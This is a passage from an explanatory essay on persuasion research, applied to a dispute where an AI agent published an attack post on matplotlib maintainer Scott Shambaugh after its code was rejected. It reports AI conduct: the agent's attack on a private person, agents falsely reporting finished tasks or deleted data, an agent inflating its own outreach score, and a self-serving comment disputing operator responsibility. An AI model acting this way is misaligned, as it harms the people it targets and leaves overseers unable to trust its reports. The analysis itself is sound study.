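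With the same figures, a missing argument is more informative than one that appears. If the author would find a given argument 90% of the time when the complaint is fair and 80% of the time when it isn't, the chances of failing to find it are 10% and 20%, so its absence halves the odds that the complaint is fair. Two arguments found and one missing give odds of 1.125 × 1.125 × 0.5, or about 0.63 to 1, and the probability drops to 39%. But few readers will notice a gap in an account that is new to them. The agent gave no example of unequal treatment to support its charge of hypocrisy, but only someone who knows how such projects work would notice that it was missing. The absence also counts for less here, because the agent hadn't searched where an example would appear.

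The probabilities in the example are invented, and they fit arguments about motive better than they fit documents. An author can produce an argument about motive in almost any quarrel. A language model makes such arguments easy to produce for either side, which pushes both probabilities closer to 1, so a reader learns even less from them. If the agent had found a message in which Shambaugh admitted to feeling threatened, that would have been strong evidence however hard the agent had looked, because such a message either exists or doesn't.

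### Does the first message weigh more?

The order of the arguments doesn't affect this calculation, because multiplying the same numbers in any order gives the same result. But order sometimes affects people's judgments. In 1925 the psychologist F. H. Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion" after finding that the arguments people met first had more effect on their final opinions. In a 1946 experiment, Solomon Asch described a person to some students as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and gave other students the same list in reverse. The students who heard the good qualities first formed a better impression of the person.

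Later work didn't support a general law. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, in the research that Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale began after the Second World War, some studies found that the first message had more influence (primacy), some that the last did (recency), and some that order didn't matter.

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell explained part of the confusion in 1959. They rearranged the transcript of a real lawsuit to put all the plaintiff's material in one block and all the defendant's in another. They varied the time between the two blocks and the time between the second block and the verdict.

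| | Verdict straight after the second side | Verdict a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Second side straight after the first | No clear order effect | First side favoured |
| Second side a week after the first | Second side favoured | No clear order effect |

Forgetting seems to explain the bottom left of the table, since people have had a week to forget the first side while the second is still fresh. It explains the top right less well. Miller and Campbell also tested what people remembered, and memory did not account for their opinions.

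Another explanation of recency is that a message has more effect the further the reader's current opinion is from it, as in a model that Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. Suppose each side's message moves a reader half of the remaining distance towards its own position. A reader who starts out 50% confident in the accusation and reads it first goes up to 75%, and the reply then brings them down to 37.5%. If the reply comes first, the reader drops to 25% and the accusation raises them to 62.5%. In both cases the reader ends up closer to the side they read last. The model predicts this for people who form an opinion after each message, but people who wait until they have read everything are more likely to favour the first side.

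Which side has the advantage also depends on how closely people read. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) varied the order of two opposing messages and how much the topic affected the reader personally. The first message had more influence on people's final judgement when they had reason to think hard, and the last had more when they had little reason to. A likely explanation is that careful readers form a firm opinion from the first message and then argue with the second, while careless readers go by whatever came last. On this evidence, the developers who cared most about the agent's complaint were the most likely to be swayed by whichever side they read first, although they were presumably also the most likely to read the full discussion.

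Answering a question between the two messages can create an order effect by itself. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. They read, in either order, about a few studies in its favour and about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the third experiment, some of them rated how trustworthy the science was after each text. In that group, the share who gave up their belief was 18 percentage points higher when the favourable studies came first. Among people who gave no ratings, order made almost no difference. Those who had just rated the science behind the favourable studies as trustworthy apparently found it awkward to then reject the scientific consensus.

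Early commitment helped the second message in that experiment, but in a public quarrel it would more often help the first. Someone who reads only the agent's post and comments that Shambaugh is a gatekeeper has publicly committed to a verdict, and would have to admit to changing sides. No one has tested this with readers of an agent's account, but it is a reason to expect people who comment to be more loyal to the first side than people who only read.

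The closest evidence on disputes comes from the 34 people in Brenner and colleagues' first experiment who read both sides. Half read the plaintiff's arguments first and half the defendant's, and order had no reliable effect. That is too few people to rule out a moderate effect, but together with the school experiment, the result suggests that the order of two accounts matters much less than whether people read the second one at all.

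In the matplotlib dispute, this research suggests that either side could have the advantage, depending on when people read each post and when they formed a view. Someone who read the agent's post and then Shambaugh's reply in one sitting, but formed a view only weeks later when his name came up again, might lean slightly towards the agent. If they had instead read the reply a week after the attack and given an opinion at once, they would lean towards Shambaugh.

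### What the dispute is about

The agent called its post "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh called his "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me". The first title draws attention to the rejection of the agent's code, and the second to the agent's attack on Shambaugh. Readers who start with the agent's post wonder whether it is fair to reject code because of who wrote it, and the agent had a respectable case that it isn't. Those who start with Shambaugh's wonder whether a program should be publishing attacks on a private person, which the agent had almost no way to defend. Two people could therefore read both accounts in full and accept the same facts, yet side with different parties because they read the accounts in a different order.

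Shambaugh contested the framing in his follow-up post, writing that the story "is not really about the role of AI in open source software" but about reputation, identity and trust. He had good reasons for that view, though it also suited him. A commenter named John was still discussing the agent's subject when he argued under the post that a rejection on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel.

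Studies of jurors suggest that an opening account shapes how people take in later evidence. The Jury Expert's *The Influence of Jurors' Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* (2011) describes a 1940 study by Weld and Danzig, in which the plaintiff's opening statement gave jurors a framework for believing that the defendant was liable. The jurors reached a decision early in the trial, and later testimony mostly changed how sure they were of it. In a 1981 experiment by Pyszczynski and Wrightsman, a prosecutor's long opening statement led people to lean fairly strongly towards guilt. These results fit the story model of juror reasoning, because an opening statement supplies a story before the evidence arrives in pieces. But the accusing side normally opens a trial, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage comes from framing and how much from going first.

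Research on headlines separates the two better, because everyone reads the headline first and only its content varies. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested headlines that were true but stressed a secondary point in the article. An example would be "Burglaries rise" above an article about a ten-year fall in burglaries with a small increase in the last year. According to *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, people who saw such a headline were less likely to remember key facts from the article than people who saw an accurate one. The headline affected what they took away even though the article gave them the correct information.

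According to the same article, most people spend more time reading headlines than full articles, so many of them read only the title. Someone who scrolled past the agent's title saw only the claim that a man named Scott Shambaugh was a gatekeeper.

However, a later frame can displace an earlier one. Lecheler and de Vreese showed 1,324 people news reports that framed an issue in different ways and followed their opinions over time. When the frames competed, the most recent had the most influence, and repeating a frame did not reliably make it stronger. This is consistent with the headline research, because a headline affects how people read the text directly below it, and a competing report has its own headline. That was a reason for Shambaugh to publish a separate post with its own title, since his comments on the pull request appeared under the agent's description of its own work.

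### Admitting the damaging facts first

An author can also gain by including some of the other side's case. Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals a damaging fact about themselves or their client before the opponent can. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested this on mock jurors. In the first study, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. In one version, nobody mentioned a damaging fact about the defendant. In another, the prosecutor raised it, and in the third, the defence lawyer raised it and the prosecutor then repeated it. The fact did significantly less harm when the defence raised it first, apparently because disclosing it made the defence more credible.

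Shambaugh was in the defendant's position, and the agent was the accuser. In the second study, the accusing side used the tactic. The 148 students heard a negligence suit in which the damaging fact concerned the plaintiff's key witness, and the tactic worked again when the witness brought up the fact himself. So the tactic can help the accusing side, at least when listeners are going to hear from both sides.

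Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the person disclosing a damaging fact didn't need to play it down. Mock jurors reinterpreted it as less damaging on their own. But the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used this tactic on them.

*Stealing thunder* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies in which only highly specific confessions protected the person confessing well. General or moderately specific confessions did not improve people's overall opinion of the person and did little to make the person seem honest.

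Revealing one's own wrongdoing before someone else does, known as stealing thunder, brings modest gains even when it works. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Canadian students were told about a politician whose team had accepted a forbidden donation. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated his trustworthiness at 3.8 when an oversight committee revealed the donation, 4.8 when he revealed it himself, and 5.6 when he also explained why he was coming forward. Across six experiments with 1,573 people, some of them about a negligent doctor, the basic advantage of self-disclosure was small (a correlation of 0.13 with trustworthiness and 0.09 with credibility). Kotowski's thesis on the tactic also describes earlier findings as commonly inconsistent.

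The agent didn't use the tactic in its attack. It could have opened with the failure of its first version, which it had described in detail the day before, and the research suggests that readers would then have found the complaint somewhat more credible. TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia blocked, came closer to using the tactic when it conceded that the block was fair. No one has tested whether a concession like that makes readers trust the rest of an agent's story.

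An accuser on a blog also has less reason to disclose damaging facts than a lawyer does. In court, the other side is certain to speak, and a damaging fact will probably come out anyway. Many of a blog's readers will never see a reply, so they will learn of such a fact only if the author mentions it.

### Shambaugh's account was also one-sided

Many people first heard of the dispute from Shambaugh, either on his blog or in news reports that relied on it. They read the agent's words in quotations he had chosen, along with his own explanation of why he closed the pull request. The points above about one-sided evidence apply to these readers too. A maintainer who had acted unfairly could also have written about overworked volunteers and tasks reserved for beginners, so those arguments should persuade a reader less than they would coming from a neutral party.

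Shambaugh's follow-up post also has a summary that is firmer than the text below it. The introduction states as fact that an AI agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack. Further down, Shambaugh calls it "entirely possible" that a person prompted the agent to do it, and argues that this wouldn't change the situation. Readers who stopped at the introduction, or remembered it better than the qualification, came away thinking the most disputed claim in the affair was a settled fact. One commenter, ag, objected that it mattered a great deal who was responsible, and thought a vengeful human was much more likely.

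Readers could check Shambaugh's account more easily than the agent's. Most of what he claimed about the pull request was on the public record, and he directed readers to the full discussion on GitHub, where they could compare the two versions. The agent's central claim was about Shambaugh's private feelings, which nobody could check. An author takes a risk by making a false or misleading statement that readers can easily catch, so the checkable parts of an account deserve more trust, but only if somebody does check them.

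Shambaugh took the agent's success among readers who followed direct links to its blog as a sign of how persuasive its post was. The same pattern would appear if his own post had persuaded readers to side with him, or if both posts had been equally persuasive in opposite directions, as the two articles about the school were.

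## Does it matter to readers that the author is an AI?

Anyone who opened the agent's blog could learn that an AI agent had written it, but this may not have helped Shambaugh much. In most experiments on text, learning that an AI wrote a message barely changes how much people agree with it, though they tend to think less of the author. Authorship ought to matter more when an agent describes its own conduct, because readers then have to take its word for what happened.

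### How persuasive is AI-written text?

The largest experiments test political persuasion, mostly through conversation. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and had most of them discuss a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's position.

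Readers can't converse with a blog post, so the 200-word messages that some participants read are a better guide to its effect than the conversations. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) more than messages it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the written messages moved readers by about 7 points. The agent's post was about 1,100 words long and attacked a person rather than defending a policy, so its effect could have been quite different.

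The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the methods that produced more claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated would persuade most, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The averages across the whole study were 5.6 claims per conversation and 16% inaccurate.

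The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. In one test, the researchers explicitly told a model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to produce many facts runs short of good ones.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans were ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points on the same scale, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

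Speed and length explain most of that lead. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

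Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to about zero.

Writing speed gives an AI less of an advantage on a blog than in a chat, because readers don't see how long a post took to write and a person with a free afternoon can fill one with facts. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, in which AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes. So in a public quarrel, the agent's main advantage is probably that it can publish quickly and at almost no cost.

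The findings about facts also apply to only part of the agent's post. The percentages and the list of Shambaugh's merged pull requests may have made the post more convincing, but these experiments can't show how much the uncheckable claims about his insecurity helped persuade readers.

Even so, people in *Just the Facts* (2026) whose belief in a conspiracy theory had weakened after a dialogue with an AI mostly credited its facts, evidence and logic. Far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. People don't always know what persuaded them, but if these participants were roughly right, telling readers that the author is an AI should change little, because facts look the same whoever supplies them.

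### Does an AI label protect readers?

The experiment most similar to reading a blog post is in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told a third of the participants that an expert AI model had written it, a third that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. In the two labelled groups, 92% believed the label.

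Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. There was no group that read no message, so some of that rise may have had other causes, but this doesn't weaken the comparison between labels. Support rose about as much with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under 2). It rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, which could easily be chance. The label also made no clear difference to how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older readers were the exception, and responded less to the message when it had the AI label than when it had the human one.

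"Expert AI model" is a flattering description, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so an unknown bot airing a grievance might be less persuasive.

An AI label lowers people's opinion of the author. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people and organisations that disclosed using AI lost trust because their work seemed less legitimate. It also describes a study by Rae, in which readers trusted a text's quality equally whatever its label, but thought a writer who had used AI was less qualified and had made less effort.

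Readers can distrust an author and still accept an argument, such as one about whether colleges should pay athletes, because they can often judge it for themselves. But if someone writes "he hid my comments because he panicked", a reader who wasn't there is relying on the writer. The experiments on policy messages may therefore underestimate how much an AI label would weaken an agent's account of a quarrel. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found a similar pattern with pictures, where labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. A realistic picture serves as evidence that something happened, and the label undermines that evidence.

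One experiment concerned personal disputes, although the AI was an adviser rather than a party. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A stronger banner, warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, lowered their trust in it. But they remained about as convinced that they had been right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small reduction in that conviction, but it would be hard to base a safeguard on it.

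The main contrary result comes from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), in which people debated a language model about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI became 7 points less confident in the theory. Those who thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker, became about 13 points less confident. This second group also saw their partner as more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

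Ballot and colleagues had expected the opposite. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had used a similar method on a wider range of theories and found no difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, or had become warier by the time of the later study. Their analysis also left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. People who believe a cover story may be easier to persuade in general, so leaving out the doubters could have inflated the effect of the human label, although the two groups had started with similar beliefs.

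Older results are just as mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But studies that measured whether arguments persuaded people, instead of asking how persuasive they seemed, have generally found smaller effects.

Some of this disagreement may arise because the studies compare the AI label with different things. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate how logical news comments were, from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation. For each participant, all the comments carried the same description of who had written them.

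| Description of the author | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human help | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI help | 3.37 |

Comments without a fallacy scored about the same under every description. When a comment did contain a fallacy, the AI label didn't make readers any stricter than no label, but the human label made them far more lenient. They also got through the comments faster with the human label. If this applies to longer texts, an agent loses little persuasiveness by admitting it is an AI but gains a good deal by passing for a person, particularly if its reasoning is poor. The agent reasoned poorly when it argued that Shambaugh must have felt threatened because he closed the pull request.

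Readers seem to benefit more from learning what an AI is trying to do than from learning that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive bot about a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The similar results are unsurprising, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew it was a chatbot. A third group also saw the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. The study can't separate the effect of knowing the bot's aim from the effect of learning that the bot was hiding that aim.

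Any reader could tell without a notice that the agent's post was arguing the agent's own case. But most people read about the quarrel before the operator published the agent's instructions, a "soul" document that describes a programming god who stands his ground. If readers had seen that document beside the post, they might have taken the indignation for a character the software was playing. No one has tested this, and some readers might have found the character appealing.

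### Do people sympathise with an AI that says it was wronged?

No experiment seems to have tested who readers think is right when an AI accuses a named person of mistreating it. The closest one involved a chatbot that complained about its working conditions.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, had 244 people label 20 pictures together with a chatbot. It labelled the first 12 correctly and the last eight wrongly, then apologised and blamed poor cooling, dust and long hours. Half the participants saw a chatbot called Jamie with a human silhouette as its picture, and the other half saw one called AI-Bot-002 with a picture of a robot. Some participants read a plain explanation, and others read one that expressed sadness, self-blame and frustration. The researchers had told everyone that the chatbot was an AI.

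The emotional wording had the larger effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated feelings such as sympathy and compassion at 4.8 on average when the chatbot wrote emotionally and 3.3 when it didn't. The human name and picture raised the average from 3.7 to 4.3. Participants also comforted the emotional chatbot more during the conversation and were more willing to help it afterwards. They responded to its scripted hardships even though they knew it was an AI.

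The agent's post had both features. It was emotional, and "MJ Rathbun" sounds like a person. One of Shambaugh's readers ran the agent's profile picture through an image search and traced it to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. (OpenClaw agents often have names that refer to crabs or lobsters.)

Li and colleagues' chatbot blamed nobody, however, and people can sympathize with a complainer without condemning the person complained about. Studies of robots suggest that sympathy and condemnation can go together. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), people felt more for an abused robot the more human it looked, and one participant wrote of imagining "a small child being bullied". Some who pitied a four-legged robot were also disgusted with the people abusing it. These participants could see the abuse, though, while the agent's readers had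 only the agent's own account of its treatment, which was the closing of a pull request.

A program's complaint could also backfire. A reader who finds it absurd for software to claim discrimination may side with the maintainer more firmly than if a person had made the same complaint. That reaction may partly explain the 245 thumbs down on the agent's GitHub comment. The experiment outlined earlier, in which some readers see a human byline on the post, could test this if researchers also asked readers how sorry they felt for the author.

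### Can an agent report reliably on its own conduct?

We usually give some weight to a person's explanation of why they did something, because they may remember what they were thinking. An agent's explanation deserves less weight because of how the software works.

OpenClaw stores an agent's personality, instructions and memories in text files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it feeds the main files to the language model at every turn, together with the current conversation. If someone asks an agent on Friday why it attacked a maintainer on Wednesday, the model that answers has any notes saved from Wednesday's session and extensive knowledge of how people justify themselves, but no record of the calculations that produced the attack. Rathbun's operator also switched the agent between models from several companies, so the model giving the explanation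 may not be the one that wrote the post.

Explanations that a model gives on the spot can be wrong too. Nahar and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who showed that irrelevant features of a prompt can steer a model's answers. For instance, after seeing examples in which the first option was always correct, models favoured the first option in a new question. They then justified the choice with explanations that read well but did not mention the pattern in the examples.

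An agent can also draw on ready-made complaints. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) used a language model to sort sentences that generalised about humans on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Of 5,248 sentences that judged humans on competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality, 53% criticised their competence. An agent that calls a human slow, insecure or afraid of being replaced may be repeating a familiar theme rather than stating something it worked out about that person.

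Agents get simpler facts wrong as well, including whether they did something. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated machines for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the machine's state showed it had not. Some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking whether the secret was gone. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study shows that such reports occur but not how common they are.

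A stranger example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a group chat and have their own computers. The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026) compares the reports of an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, with its logs. The agent was meant to build relationships with open-source maintainers by posting technical comments. On 17 September 2026 it reported that its "relationship quality" had risen from 35 to 98.2 out of 100 in under four hours. Its logs show no reply from anyone outside the experiment in that time. The agent had counted seven comments that two other accounts had written before it posted anything. It later cut the score to about 30.

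Some of the logs were unreliable too. One of the agent's scripts printed the fixed text "EXECUTING NOW" without contacting GitHub. The logs also recorded three comments that can no longer be found on GitHub, perhaps because someone removed them. The Stochastic Parrot is itself a machine-run site, so its audit needs checking too, but it illustrates that a log the agent writes is another of the agent's own reports and not a separate record like the logs GitHub keeps.

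Rathbun's own remarks about its operator are just as hard to rely on. After the attack but before the operator came forward, the agent posted a comment, which Shambaugh reproduces, saying it had been "deployed by MJ (crabby-rathbun)". It said "MJ" had told it to work things out with maintainers and not to waste tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) on arguing. But crabby-rathbun is the agent's own GitHub account, so read literally, the comment says that the agent deployed and advised itself. Shambaugh found the comment confused and gave it little weight.

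Part of the comment may be true. The agent said the advice came after the matplotlib incident, and the operator later recalled telling it around that time to act more professionally. But the operator's statement is the better evidence, and without it nobody could have known which part to believe.

The agent also used its comment to dispute, fluently, the view that operators are responsible for what their agents do, but its conclusion doesn't hold up. It wrote that it could "only operate within the parameters I was given", yet OpenClaw lets agents rewrite their own instructions. It asked what an operator can do to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt, though an operator can switch it off. It claimed that a boss who objects only after the damage is done bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, when most people would say the opposite. Someone skimming the comment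 would find a calm, well-organised argument with an analogy from office life.

Public logs can correct some of this, but they can't show who gave the agent its instructions. Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but much of it was a response to other people, so he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake.

The operator's unreleased messages would show whether anyone ordered the attack. Dated copies of the soul document would show who wrote its combative lines, provided the agent couldn't edit the copies.

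Even a complete log would not prove why the agent attacked. To investigate the cause, researchers could run the same model many times with the same files and messages, changing one thing at a time. Suppose it wrote an attack in 40 of 100 runs with the instruction to stand its ground, and in 5 of 100 without it. That would be good evidence that the instruction mattered, whatever reason the agent gave for the attack.

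## Why do corrected claims go on influencing people?

If the operator's messages came out and contradicted the agent's story, readers who had believed the story would learn that it was wrong, but it might still affect how they thought about the dispute. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which a claim goes on affecting people's reasoning after they have read, and often accepted, its correction. A correction is any statement that an earlier claim was false or misleading. Strictly, a retraction is a correction in which the original source withdraws its claim, but laboratory researchers use the word for any bare statement that a claim was wrong.

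Almost all the experiments on the effect use short, invented news reports. No published test seems to have used an AI agent's account of a quarrel, so any conclusion drawn from those experiments about the matplotlib case is an inference.

### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used it in a 1988 study. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993) described two experiments with the same story, and their 1994 article made the story famous and gave the effect its name.

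In one of them, 61 students read 13 short messages about the investigation. The fourth message suggested that a short circuit in a closet had started the fire. In the fifth, a police investigator named Lucas passed on reports that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages mentioned oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain. In the eleventh message, Lucas reported that the closet had been empty.

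The students wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes and answered a questionnaire. In ten questions they had to recall facts from the messages, and in ten they had to make inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. Two more questions were about whether they had noticed any correction. A coder who didn't know which version each student had read counted the answers that fitted the withdrawn claim. These included mentions of paint or gas, mentions of the closet without noting that it was empty, and suggestions that someone had been careless.

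Students who had read the correction gave 3.40 such answers on average, and students who had read only the claim gave 3.88. That difference could easily be chance, even though 80% of the corrected group remembered the correction. Another group read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas. They gave only 1.13 such answers, although 80% of them remembered what the shop sold. So the claim kept its influence because it explained the fire, and not just because it brought paint and gas to mind.

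Students can give an answer that fits the claim without believing it. Someone who mentions paint when asked about toxic fumes may just be offering the only idea they got from the story. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students, including those who had read no correction, named the paint and gas.

### Whom to compare corrected readers with

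Researchers need at least two comparison groups. One reads the claim without a correction, so researchers can measure how much the correction reduced the claim's influence. Another never reads the claim, which lets them measure how much influence remains after the correction.

In the best-known experiment in the 1994 article, corrected readers relied on the claim more than people who had read from the start that the closet was empty. The difference was 1.52 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated this comparison online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the claim. Corrected readers gave that answer an average of 21.7 points out of 60, and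 people who had never read the claim gave it 15.8, close to the 15 it would get if the points were spread evenly. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

A correction usually has to mention the claim, so it can also introduce the claim to people who had not heard it. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions*, tested this by giving some people only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. They later mentioned paint and gas about as often as people who had read both the original report and the correction. The result was the same for 157 people who typed their answers and 166 who allocated points.

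Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that people remember the paint and forget that it came up only in a denial. Laurent and colleagues point out that the correction may instead have worked, bringing both groups down to the same low level. A group that had never heard of the paint would have helped settle this. Connor Desai and Reimers left one out because they thought such people would hardly ever mention paint or gas unprompted. Johnson and Seifert's figures support that assumption for typed answers, where such a group made only 0.29 direct mentions on average. The assumption is weaker when people allocate points, because the list of answers itself suggests the paint.

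Many people first learned of the agent's accusations from Shambaugh's reply, which had to repeat them to answer them. If Connor Desai and Reimers are right, some of those readers may remember that someone called him an insecure gatekeeper and forget the context.

### A gap in the story

Johnson and Seifert argue that people keep relying on the claim because they need it to make sense of what happened. Without the paint and gas, a reader can't easily explain explosions and oily smoke in a warehouse full of envelopes. This explanation is close to the story model of how jurors reason, and it predicts that a correction will work better if it offers another cause.

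To test this, Johnson and Seifert gave 81 students a version of the story. Some of them also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums. The table shows the average number of answers that fitted each cause.

| What the students read | Answers that fitted paint and gas | Answers that fitted arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
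| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Empty closet from the start, and signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The correction alone made almost no difference to how much students used the withdrawn claim, although 95% of those who read the correction remembered it. When the story also pointed to arson, students used the claim much less, almost as little as people who had never read it. But in a count of only the direct mentions of the paint or gas that didn't acknowledge the correction, students with the arson evidence still averaged 3.25, compared with 0.29 among those who had never read about the closet's supposed contents.

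Connor Desai and Reimers repeated part of this experiment and found weaker support. A correction that gave an alternative cause worked better on average than a bare correction, but when participants typed their answers, the data were inconclusive about whether the difference was real.

In its post, the agent also supplied a cause by claiming that Shambaugh felt threatened. If the results from the fire story apply here, his explanation that the project had reserved the task for newcomers weakened that claim more than a bare denial would have.

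### Two memories that stay apart

Other researchers think readers remember both the claim and its correction but sometimes fail to retrieve the correction. On this view, a question about the fire brings the paint to mind automatically, while remembering that the report was wrong takes effort and doesn't always succeed. A person can therefore recall the correction when asked about it but not think of it while explaining the explosions.

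This explanation predicts that people will rely less on a withdrawn claim if they have a reason to check their memories. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning about the effect, given before people read the material, reduced their reliance on the withdrawn claim. A general reminder that the media don't always check their facts helped less. But someone who has read a warning may also read the correction more carefully, so we can't tell whether the warning helped while people were reading or while they were remembering.

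People may also fail to connect a claim with its correction. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review, describes how a weak link between the two lets people recall the claim without the correction. If this is the main problem, repeating the claim next to its correction should help. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, recorded the eye movements of 74 students who read pairs of short news articles. In some pairs, the second article corrected the cause given in the first. Students put more effort into reading the corrections, but they read faster overall when the correction restated the original claim, perhaps because they no longer had to make the connection themselves. Skilled readers also benefited more from corrections. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude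 change* similarly links people's response to a correction with their ability to reason about unfamiliar material, but not with how much they enjoy thinking.

Other evidence counts against the explanation that people fail to connect the correction to the claim. People find it harder to combine information from different episodes of a story, so if that explanation were right, a break in the action between a claim and its correction should increase the claim's influence. In *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect using an event segmentation approach*, such a break made no difference in one experiment and reduced the claim's influence in another. The reduction is easier to explain if the break made the correction more memorable.

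### Does the damage happen during reading?

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested whether the effect arises while people read or while they remember. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had stopped drawing water from a river full of dead fish. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later reported that there was no evidence against the company. Each reporter was either a journalist who had been right about something in the past or a blogger who had been wrong.

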